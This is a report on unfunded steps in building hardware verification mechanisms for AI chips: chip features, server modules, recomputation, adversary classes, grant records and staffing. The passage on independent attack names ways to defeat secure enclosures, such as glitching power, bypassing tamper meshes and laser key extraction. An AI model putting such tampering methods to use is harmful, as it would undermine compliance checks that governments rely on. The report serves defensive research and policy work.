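# Unfunded gaps in developing AI hardware verification mechanisms

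## What is being built and the steps to a working system

Hardware verification mechanisms are devices, chip features and data center instruments that let one party check how another uses its AI chips. The most capable AI systems train and run on specialized processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the tens of thousands in large data centers. People who want to check compliance with AI rules have turned to hardware because chips cannot be copied the way code and data can, and because a handful of firms, most of them in the United States and allied countries, control the supply of advanced chips.

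Most of the work so far is policy analysis and early prototypes. Some of the people doing this work say that three of the steps between a prototype and a system governments could rely on lack funding: making custom chips, testing prototypes against attackers as capable as an intelligence service, and running trials in working data centers. Judging that claim requires knowing what the devices should do and the order of the work.

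### Why check, and why not simply look

If the United States and China agreed that developers must test every very capable model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely, a government that followed the rule while its rival secretly broke it could fall behind. A government that expects this will hesitate to sign. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, starts from this problem. It concludes from the history of arms control that rivals do cooperate against extreme shared dangers, but perhaps only if each can check on the other. Companies under one country's law face a milder version of the problem, in which each cuts corners because it suspects its competitors are doing the same.

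Few developers would let inspectors read what is on their machines, which hold model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), training data, code and customers' traffic. A thief who takes the weights has the product. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that leaks could defeat the purpose of an agreement, because a developer who learns of a rival's breakthrough can use it, and even the fear of leaks gives everyone a reason to hurry. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip with a back door for US agencies, which never caught on, partly because of privacy objections. A verification device therefore has to disclose only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a model went through the required test. The prover is the party whose computing is examined,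 and the verifier is the party that examines it.

Baker and colleagues say the verifier must confirm that the prover's declared uses are what the prover claims, and must also rule out undeclared uses, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. Hardware devices help mainly with known data centers. For hidden ones, a government would need intelligence services, whistleblowers or some way of tracking chips.

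### Three families of mechanism

**Features inside the AI chip.** Many chips can already perform attestation, meaning they sign a statement about their own identity and the software they run. Confidential Computing, a feature that Nvidia and others sell, runs work in a sealed part of the processor and gives outsiders evidence of which code ran there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a conference talk (Aarne, 2025), described these tools as a patchwork that still needed engineering and precise standards before it could cover a whole data center. Chips also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic, memory accesses and power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are poorly protected against an owner who wants to falsify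 them. Researchers use the term hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) for any change to AI hardware, or to the software that runs on it, that makes the hardware's use easier to verify. Changing the chip itself gives the best view of its work but takes the longest. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) of a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA estimates that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts until its new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

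**Devices attached to servers.** Engineers can retrofit these devices to existing servers. A network tap copies the traffic on a data link so that someone can later compare what the chips sent one another with what the operator declared. A power meter gives less specific evidence. Large training runs draw high, steady power, but so do climate models and molecular simulations, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. A secure module sits closer to the chip. The most ambitious version is the proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that could check or enforce many different rules on an AI chip.

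In **recomputation**, the verifier arranges for a sample of the data center's recorded work to be re-run and the results compared with the record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes one way to do this without exposing the data. Taps record all the traffic but send the verifier only hashes, which are short codes that commit the prover to a record without revealing it. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching records into a sealed computer inside its own building. The computer re-runs the work and reports only whether the work complied.

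Sampling works because the verifier needs to find only one false record. If the verifier re-runs one job in a hundred and the prover has falsified 300 jobs, the chance that the verifier re-runs at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 95%. This is the chance of catching the prover only if a re-run always exposes a false record, which nobody has established. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to survive partial re-running is an unsolved problem. They also devote an appendix to making AI models repeat their outputs exactly, since two honest runs of the same job can differ.

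### How hard the other side will try

Whether any of these devices is good enough depends on who wants to defeat it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings.

A minimal adversary is an owner with little reason to interfere with the device, so ordinary commercial security may be enough. A covert adversary will break a rule if it expects to get away with it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the condition for deterring a covert adversary from cryptography. The condition is that *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from exposure and *G* the gain from cheating. The defender can therefore succeed without perfect security. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via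 Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the covert adversary as an attacker who loses the first time anyone detects the cheating, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender loses after a single breach. An overt adversary has decided to leave the agreement, so it no longer cares about exposure and wants the chips to keep working without the device.

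Petrie and Aarne class even companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state that has signed a treaty is also a covert adversary, though it might assign hundreds of specialists to cheating, and a state that renounces the treaty might assign thousands. The classes describe an adversary's willingness to cheat openly, not its resources, so a "state-level attacker", one with the money, laboratories, staff and time of a national intelligence service, can be covert or overt.

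The enclosure needed depends on whether the adversary is covert or overt. Against a covert adversary, it can be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can tell afterwards that someone has opened it. Against an overt one, it has to be tamper-responsive, erasing its keys or disabling the chip before the attacker gets through. Tamper-responsive enclosures are much harder to get working.

### One module, from drawing to data center

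One example of a verification mechanism is a security module for a GPU server, a small processor on a plug-in card inside an enclosure that also holds the server's GPUs. It records what the GPUs do and signs the records with a secret key. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the module loses the key and can no longer sign.

**Paper design.** The designer first chooses where to put the card. Petrie and Aarne discuss the slot for the server's management module, which is convenient because an operator can swap the module without replacing the main board. But the slot is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed the card false readings. The network card is on that path and carries the traffic between servers, but operators are far less willing to let outsiders replace it. The designer must also decide how much to put inside the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole tray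 or rack is quicker to design than one fitted to each chip, but it contains more parts that can break down, and a single breach exposes more GPUs.

This step produces a set of requirements, a choice of parts and an argument that the parts would suffice. That argument can rest on little evidence. For example, the MIRI post expects that defense can beat attack in a guarded building, but according to the post itself, this expectation is based on a three-week research sprint. A design on paper also cannot show how much the module would slow the chip. Ansari calls this an open engineering question for designs that route all of a chip's traffic through a checking processor.

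**Bench prototype.** An engineer puts the module's logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed after manufacture, or writes it as firmware for a processor already in the server. The engineer also surrounds a tray with a mesh of fine conductors, and the module monitors the mesh for the electrical changes that drilling would cause. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data center hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years. This step produces working code and measurements of what the sensors detect and miss.

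Prototypes often do not yet include security. Petrie and Aarne, for example, propose deferring the security and auditability requirements for one of theirs. Heat also makes secure enclosures difficult to build. Research on them has mostly dealt with low-power devices such as smart cards, while a current GPU gives off as much as 1,200 watts, which has to escape through the same enclosure that keeps intruders out. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips, and that doing so may be difficult without the chip designers' help. They suggest starting with FPGAs as a substitute, but an anti-tamper mesh that works around an FPGA may still fail around an AI chip.

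**Custom chip, where the design needs one.** A tapeout is the point at which a finished chip design goes to a factory, though the term is also used loosely for the whole first production of a custom chip. Whether the module needs a custom chip depends largely on where the designer puts it. In the management slot, the module handles little data, so the finished product could plausibly keep an FPGA. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in this, since an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect for hidden alterations. On the network path, the module must keep up with cards that move 800 gigabits a second, which makes dedicated circuits much more attractive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, and advise first spending 2 to 4 person-years on finding out whether existing network cards would be enough.

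A chip comes back from the factory with its real speed, size and weaknesses, but without proof that the factory made what the designer drew. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the countermeasures against tampering between design and manufacture and finds none sufficient on its own. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* concludes that the field should largely stop trying to make complex processors that two rival states both trust, and that each side should instead use its own devices to check the other's.

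**Independent attack.** Next, people who did not build the module try to defeat it, which security engineers call red-teaming. They may glitch its power supply at the instant it checks its software, open the enclosure without disturbing the mesh, or read the key out of the circuit with a laser. The useful result is an estimate of how many hours and what equipment an attack takes, and how much of that is needed again for the next unit. A rule about 100,000 GPUs would still work if an attack took a month per server, but not if a technician could repeat it in ten minutes.

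This figure is largely missing today. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. When they wrote, four commercial devices held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, because someone did break an older IBM device. A failed attack shows only that a particular team with a particular budget failed. A real adversary could buy copies and practice for years, or plant a flaw if it had a part in the design.

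In a **field trial**, the module is installed in a data center that runs real workloads for a real operator. A testbed is AI hardware set aside for developing and attacking such devices, and a few are now running. One difference between the two is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Some repairs will require opening an enclosure, which is the event the module is meant to report. Even if each of 10,000 enclosures gave only one false alarm in ten years, there would be nearly three a day.

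A trial gives failure rates, repair procedures and some idea of what the operator's staff will tolerate. It gives little evidence about cheating, because the operator hosting it has agreed to cooperate.

**Deployment.** Deploying thousands of modules requires a supply chain that both sides can inspect, teams to install the modules and return unannounced, and a rule for changing the software. Petrie and Aarne propose that a module accept an update only when an agreed number of named parties have signed it. They aimed for readiness by 2027, in time for data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030, and thought two to four years feasible if the parts fitted existing servers without much trouble. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the chip designers. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop security features inside the chip.

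The module produces evidence about compliance with an agreement only at this point, and people still have to interpret it. A record that fails to match may result from cheating or an accidental bit flip, so the two governments must agree in advance on how to tell which. Few designs will go through the steps once and in order. If an attack succeeds, engineers must redesign the module and may need another tapeout.

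### What "unfunded" can mean

When someone says that one of these steps has no funding, four different things may be true of it.

These gaps may be unfunded because nobody has asked for funding. Baker and colleagues list pilot programs and red-teaming among the field's needs, but a listed need has no team, budget or proposal behind it, so funders have had nothing to consider. If that is the reason, the next step is for somebody to write a proposal.

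A step may also be unfunded because funders saw a proposal and declined it. This is hard to establish from outside because public grant records show awards but not refusals. The funders may have judged the step premature, too expensive, or likely to happen without their help, and any of those judgments could be right.

In other cases, money is available but there is no team to take it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the field as short of people as well as of a shared plan. The step most clearly exposed to this problem is the attack on the module, which requires people who know both how to break secure hardware and how a GPU server works. A larger grant would not produce more of these people, at least not within a year.

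Finally, someone may have funded the work without disclosing it. Petrie and Aarne mention rumors of private US government projects with more advanced physical defenses than the public ones, and note that the makers of top-rated enclosures publish little about how they work. They also expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially, to protect their own model weights. The absence of public records is fairly good evidence that nobody is funding field trials, which need a data center operator and are hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence that nobody is funding attack testing, because the people who do it best have reasons not to publish.

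## Where the money and people have gone

Public grant records for hardware verification contain one round devoted entirely to FlexHEG prototypes and one larger call for hardware work, whose recipients are not public. The other recorded funding went mostly to organizations that study verification alongside many other subjects.

### The 2024 prototype round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2024 it opened a separate round for FlexHEG work with a call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, and estimated that it would give out $1 million to $4 million.

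SFF wanted teams to build and document prototypes within 12 months. Teams would typically start at level 2 to 4 on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to grade how close an invention is to working use, and finish at level 6 or 7. Levels 2 to 4 range from a worked-out concept to parts that function in a laboratory. Level 7 means a prototype demonstrated in its intended setting, which for a data center device is close to a field trial. Both companies and charities could apply. Teams had to release their designs as open source by default, except for parts that publication might weaken, such as tamper-evidence features. SFF also offered to pay extra for speed.

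Four recommenders estimated how much good more money would do for each application, and the donors decided how much to defer to each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then announced $4.1 million in grants, slightly more than it had estimated.

| Grantee | Type | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 | General support |
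| Earendil | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 | General support of Security Layers Project |
| Earendil | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 | General support of Standards Infrastructure Project |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 | General support |
| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 | General support |
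| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 | General support |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 | General support |
| Mila | Research institute | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 | General support |
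| **Total** | | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** | |

Tallinn gave 66% of the money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, gave 24%, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson gave 10%. Three companies building devices received $3.03 million, or 74%, and universities received $1.02 million, or 25%. Tallinn funded only companies and supplied 89% of what they received. Borgeson supplied the remaining $333,000. The Future of Life Institute funded only universities and nonprofits.

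If an engineer costs about $200,000 a year with equipment and overheads, $4.1 million pays for roughly 20 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an open-source processor block alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. The round could therefore pay for components and early prototypes, but it was too small to bring a complete FlexHEG to the readiness SFF had described.

SFF asked applicants for clear success criteria and delivery dates. But its announcement describes every grant as general support, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to enclosures, processors or tests. SFF also warned that some grants might not go ahead.

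### Longview's 2025 call

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs several pooled funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 6, 2025, offered $2 million to $10 million in total for five kinds of work:

- **Designs and prototypes.** Longview's priorities were chips that can prove roughly where they are, chips that slow down without a valid license, limits on how fast data can leave a machine that holds model weights, and sensors that infer a workload from signals such as power draw.
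- **Enclosures** that operators could retrofit to leading Nvidia GPUs with little loss of performance, with air or liquid cooling.
- **Red-teaming** of both new mechanisms and the security features already in AI chips. Longview was open to paying a dedicated team, running a closed contest among vetted experts, or running an open one.
- **A focused research organization for FlexHEG**, meaning a full-time team set up to complete one engineering project. Longview might seed it with $2 million to $10 million and wanted working FlexHEGs within two to three years.
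- **Workshops and conferences**, to bring hardware security specialists together with machine learning researchers, funders and officials.

The seed grant for the FlexHEG organization had the same range as the whole call, $2 million to $10 million. A $10 million grant would have left nothing for the other four areas, and even a $2 million grant would have taken at least a fifth of the budget. Longview did not say how it would divide the money.

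Longview wanted mechanisms deployable on current hardware within one to five years. It preferred firmware updates and retrofits to anything that required chipmakers to redesign their products. A proposal for new features inside a GPU would have scored poorly on this criterion, but a custom chip for a retrofitted module could still have qualified. Longview also looked for founders with experience in hardware design and manufacturing.

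The call also asked for devices that could withstand covert adversaries, which Longview called the "sweet spot" for technical work. It thought that overt adversaries probably could not be stopped from tampering, and that minimal ones could be checked without special hardware. This goal was more modest than SFF's, which was to resist even state-level adversaries, although SFF too thought it enough to make attacks unattractively expensive. Longview did not expect its money to complete the work on tamper resistance, and it invited proposals to plan a larger effort, such as a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

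Of the three steps that people describe as unfunded, the call explicitly covered red-teaming. It allowed for custom chips but did not request them. Field trials were not among its five areas, although Longview wanted the location prototype to show that the method would work at scale across data centers.

Longview Philanthropy has not publicly named the projects it funded through the call, either in the call itself or in its summary of its 2025 work on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the summary, Longview says it helped "catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025, which suggests that it made some grants. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, made six grants that year. Longview describes them as work on policy, discussions between the United States and China, and evaluating AI systems, and does not mention hardware devices. Any hardware grants probably came from its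 private funds, such as the Frontier AI Fund, which is open to people who give more than $100,000. Longview sends reports on those funds only to the donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects.

The amount that reached hardware teams could be anywhere in the advertised range, or below it if Longview found too few good applicants. Longview's grants may include the kind of red-teaming that others call unfunded.

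### Money since the two calls

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a single round in 2025, with no separate track for hardware. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, all of it Tallinn's money. None of the companies or university groups from the 2024 round is on the list, which does not show whether they were still spending their earlier grants, did not apply, or applied and were turned down.

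Five organizations that have published on verification or AI chip governance do appear:

| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $572,000 | $300,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $0 |
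| **Total** | **$4,268,000** | **$2,410,000** |

The total is slightly more than the whole 2024 hardware round, but it is general support for groups that work on many subjects, and only a small part of it can have paid for verification research. More than half of it is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organization raises money from others.

The best public overview for 2026 is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of 13 funders by a platform for public grant proposals, last updated on November 1. SFF's main round grew to $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn gave $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $29.03 million. The bulletin does not break the grants down by subject, but it still lists hardware-level controls on AI among Tallinn's priorities. SFF also ran three themed rounds in 2026 of $2 million to $4 million each, about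 the size of the FlexHEG round, but their themes were climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

Records for the other large funders are thinner:

- **Coefficient Giving**, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest funder of AI safety and draws mainly on Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants database is incomplete. It omits, for instance, a grant of $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026. Manifund's profile mentions no grant for hardware verification. Since September 2026 Coefficient has also invited founders of new AI safety organizations to seek anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so a verification company could in principle apply for far more than Longview offered.
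- **Lightcone Commons**, a new platform that pools donors' money, expected to give about $45 million in its first round. By November 1 it had told at least one applicant the outcome, but had published neither a list of grantees nor a total.
- **The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF)** says it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund's own database estimates that the fund has given $47 million in all, but can itemize only 9% of it.
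- **The GTR AI Safety Fund** is the only one of the 13 whose profile names verification among its subjects. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to spend over three to seven years. The fund covers several other subjects too, and has not published grant sizes.

Government money is even harder to find. ARIA commissioned a three-part FlexHEG study, but its price is not public. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the web page for a £59 million program, lists past and current calls on subjects such as mathematical proof, cybersecurity and AI in safety-critical industries, but it does not list the study or any call for hardware verification. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each. Its subjects are interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, so a hardware team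 would have to argue that its work counts as assurance.

Private investment arrived in late 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a business newsletter article, the 15-person company Lucid Computing closed a $13 million seed round on November 4. This one company raised more than three times the amount of the 2024 FlexHEG round. Its product uses hardware attestation to prove where an AI model ran, and is meant for customers who must show, for example, that their data stayed in the European Union. A tool built for such customers only has to withstand a minimal adversary, but it shares components with a treaty verification device, and engineers who learn to make location proofs reliable for banks could later work on harder versions.

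### How much in all

Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical verification research aimed at international coordination, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million (about $7 million to $13 million). Milton runs Amodo, the Sheffield research company that received the largest single grant in the 2024 round. He wants the British government to fund the field and says he is "talking our own book", so he has a commercial reason to describe it as small and open to newcomers.

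The grant records are at least consistent with Milton's figure. The 2024 round of $4.1 million plus Longview's $2 million to $10 million gives $6.1 million to $14.1 million, or about £4.6 million to £10.6 million, which is nearly the same as his lower range. The £15 million ceiling leaves at least £4 million for the ARIA study, the companies' own funds and any unpublished grants. Milton does not explain his method, and if he started from the same public grants, the agreement does not independently confirm his figure.

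Milton's estimate of about 15 full-time engineers allows a rougher check of the total. If each costs £150,000 a year, the payroll is about £2.3 million a year, or nearly £4 million for the 20 months between the end of 2024 and his article. With equipment and earlier work, a total somewhat above £5 million is plausible. A total near £15 million would require more people than he counts or expensive hardware.

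Hardware could use up the difference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. A single rack would have taken three-quarters of the 2024 round. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is more than Milton believes everyone has spent on the subject so far.

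Lucid's $13 million does not belong in Milton's total because the company raised it after he wrote, has presumably spent little of it, and sells a commercial product. Counting all hardware attestation for AI as verification would give a much larger sum than Milton's, and including chipmakers' spending would raise it further.

### How many people

IFP says that "by some optimistic measures" barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers on fewer than a dozen projects. Most of the difference probably comes from what each is counting, but neither has published a list of names, so the two figures cannot be reconciled person by person.

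IFP counts people who work on the subject, and its estimate appears generous. Such a count can include a policy researcher who writes one paper a year on chip governance, a doctoral student at one of the four universities in the 2024 round, and a professor who spends a day a week on the project. Milton counts only full-time engineers, and his spending estimate covers only work aimed at international coordination. He would probably not count an engineer at a company like Lucid, although Lucid alone employs as many people as he counts in total.

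IFP and Milton also have reason to stress how few people there are, since both argue for public money. IFP's figure is safer to quote as an upper estimate because IFP itself calls it optimistic. Milton's is more useful for judging how fast anyone could build a device. If all 15 engineers worked only on Petrie and Aarne's open-source processor block, they would need between eight months and almost three years.

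Milton adds that fewer than three projects have more than five full-time staff. With 15 engineers spread over as many as 11 projects, the average is between one and two each. A team of that size can build a bench prototype but cannot easily also maintain it, attack it and negotiate with a data center operator, and losing one person may end the project. A new grant to a two-person project mostly pays for hiring, and the candidates with the right experience already have well-paid jobs at chip and AI companies.

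### Analysis and engineering

People in the field often say that most of its output is policy analysis. One way to test this is to sort some of its publications. A convenience sample of nine, from 2024 to 2026 where they carry dates, shows the pattern:

| Work | Kind |
|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Policy and technical analysis |
| O'Gara and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* | Policy and technical analysis |
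| CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* | Policy and technical analysis |
| Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Policy and technical analysis |
| Ilhan and colleagues, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* | Survey of methods |
| Aarne, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* | Conference talk |
| Petrie and Aarne, *Part II* | Engineering design on paper |
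| *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* | Engineering design on paper |
| MIRI, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* | Engineering design on paper |

Six of the nine papers analyze policy or review existing techniques, and three work out a design. None reports measurements from a device its authors built. The sample favors analysis because works that explain how the mechanisms operate are mostly surveys and reports. A count of papers from hardware security conferences would look different. The three design papers cover engineering questions about bandwidth, attack routes and staffing, so "policy analysis" is too narrow a label.

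Longview Philanthropy's call gives a second sample, selected by someone else, because it cites earlier work on the mechanisms Longview wanted to fund. For location checks, it cited a literature review and an initial prototype that still needed better accuracy and resistance to attack, and that relied on the server's ordinary processor being trustworthy. For licenses that expire, it cited two published designs and asked applicants to build them. So one of the two mechanisms had reached a first prototype by 2025. IFP similarly wrote in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies were not yet working prototypes.

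Unlike the publications, the publicly recorded money labeled for hardware verification has gone mostly to engineering. Three-quarters of the 2024 round went to companies that build things, and four of Longview's five areas were engineering or testing. Grants to think tanks and research institutes have also supported analysis, but those grants pay for work on export controls, AI legislation and many other topics too.

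Few prototypes have been published, partly because devices take longer to produce than reports, and the 2024 teams would have received their money around the start of 2025 at the earliest. Companies also have less reason to publish than think tanks do, and SFF exempted tamper-evidence designs from its open-source rule. Some of the work is only now becoming visible. Milton, for example, mentions a pilot that Amodo is building in Sheffield to verify inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Publications therefore understate engineering's share of the work, though probably not by enough to reverse the conclusion, because about 15 full-time engineers cannot have built many unpublished devices.

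### The same few people

The funders, advisers, authors and grantees in this field overlap a great deal. Aarne is an author of three of the nine works in the sample, and Gabriel Kulp of RAND of two. Both calls for proposals used their earlier research. SFF referred applicants to reports from RAND and CNAS as examples of the mechanisms it had in mind, and Longview Philanthropy took its three classes of adversary from the CNAS report. Longview also asked for prototypes of license designs by Petrie and by Kulp and colleagues.

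Some researchers also advise funders. Yonadav Shavit wrote a 2023 paper, cited by Longview, on how chip owners could prove what they computed. According to Manifund, he now sits on the advisory board of an AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the same board.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in its 2025 round, in which MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders. SFF recorded that $1,561,000 of this came from a separate group of recommenders to which neither man belonged, and only $46,000 from theirs. Soares is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, as is Zvi Mowshowitz, another of SFF's 2025 recommenders.

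The donors overlap as well. Tallinn paid for most of the 2024 hardware round, all of SFF's 2025 round and more than half of its 2026 main round. When Lightcone Commons launched, he promised it $10 million if others gave the same amount. Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient's money and also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons. An applicant to SFF, Coefficient and Lightcone Commons is therefore asking for money that comes largely from two people.

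Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field with perhaps 50 specialists. A funder evaluating an enclosure has to ask someone who understands enclosures, and that person probably has a project of their own or a friend who does. SFF's procedure gives unusual ideas some protection because it favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

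A more serious problem is that everyone may make the same mistake. SFF's round centered on one architecture, a secure processor that all parties to an agreement would trust, and Longview offered up to $10 million for an organization to develop it. If *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is right to advise against such processors, a large part of the earliest money went toward a component that the field may not need, although the enclosures and tamper sensors would still be useful. Funders with other advisers might have supported a wider range of approaches.

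Dependence on a few donors also makes the work fragile. A company whose first grant came from Tallinn had no SFF hardware round to apply to the next year, and only Longview was openly soliciting proposals for such devices. Recommendations can also change after a funder announces them. Manifund notes that SFF's 2026 main round shrank by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after its publication.

### Compared with the rest of AI safety

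The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. That sum adds up Manifund's own estimates:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million |
| SFF | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million |
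| AISTOF | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10 million |
| Manifund | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million |

Milton's highest figure, £15 million (about $20 million), is 1.1% of this, and his lowest, £5 million, is under 0.4%. These percentages overstate verification's share because they compare several years of spending with one year of giving.

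The $1.85 billion total is rough and probably too high. It includes some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks outside AI. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Verification's share of AI safety funding stays small under any reasonable correction. For example, replacing Coefficient's figure with the $409 million that Manifund records for 2025 cuts the total to about $1.26 billion and raises verification's share only to 1.6%.

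A small share does not by itself prove neglect. Much AI safety work is research on models, which far more people can do, and a field of 15 engineers could not sensibly spend $100 million next year. But a lack of money among philanthropists as a group probably does not explain the gap. The 2024 round cost less than a quarter of one percent of what these funders expected to give in 2026, so they could easily afford to repeat it every year. The obstacle must be something else, such as a shortage of proposals or staff.

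### What grant records miss

Private gifts are the most obvious omission. Longview reports its private funds only to donors, the OpenAI Foundation had not published its list of AI grants by November 2026, and AISTOF itemizes almost none of its giving. A donor can also give directly to a company, which need not disclose the gift.

General support also hides spending on verification, because the public record shows the grant but not how it was used. RAND, MIRI or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy can each assign a researcher to verification for a year without any grant mentioning it. A university's spending is similarly hidden when it pays a professor's salary while a small grant covers the equipment. Together, these contributions may well exceed the price of a few prototypes, but most pay for analysis, so they do little to fill the gaps in chips, attack testing and trials.

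Investments such as Lucid's seed round would not appear in any grant database either. Manifund reports that Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and that the equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient keeps no financial stake. A verification company could also receive money this way.

Chipmakers' own research is probably the largest missing item. Nvidia had to design, test and maintain Confidential Computing, along with the keys and attestation it depends on. Companies do not report what such features cost, but the engineers who build them very likely outnumber the 15 Milton counts. A verification system could use the parts these engineers produce, but they design them to protect paying customers. A treaty verifier would need evidence that the parts also hold up when the customer is trying to cheat.

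## Which steps expert assessments say are furthest behind

Three assessments come closest to identifying which step is holding up the others, which can't be worked out from grant totals. RAND researchers listed unsolved problems, a group led from Oxford estimated how long a working system would take, and Amodo Design, the Sheffield company that Milton runs, graded progress on 17 pieces of engineering work.

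### RAND's list of unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues based their July 2025 working paper on a literature review, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis. RAND released it before formal peer review. The question they set themselves was how one state could check another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months, if the other state was determined to hide a violation. They found six approaches:

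| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, and secured chips re-run samples of the declared work | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
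| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
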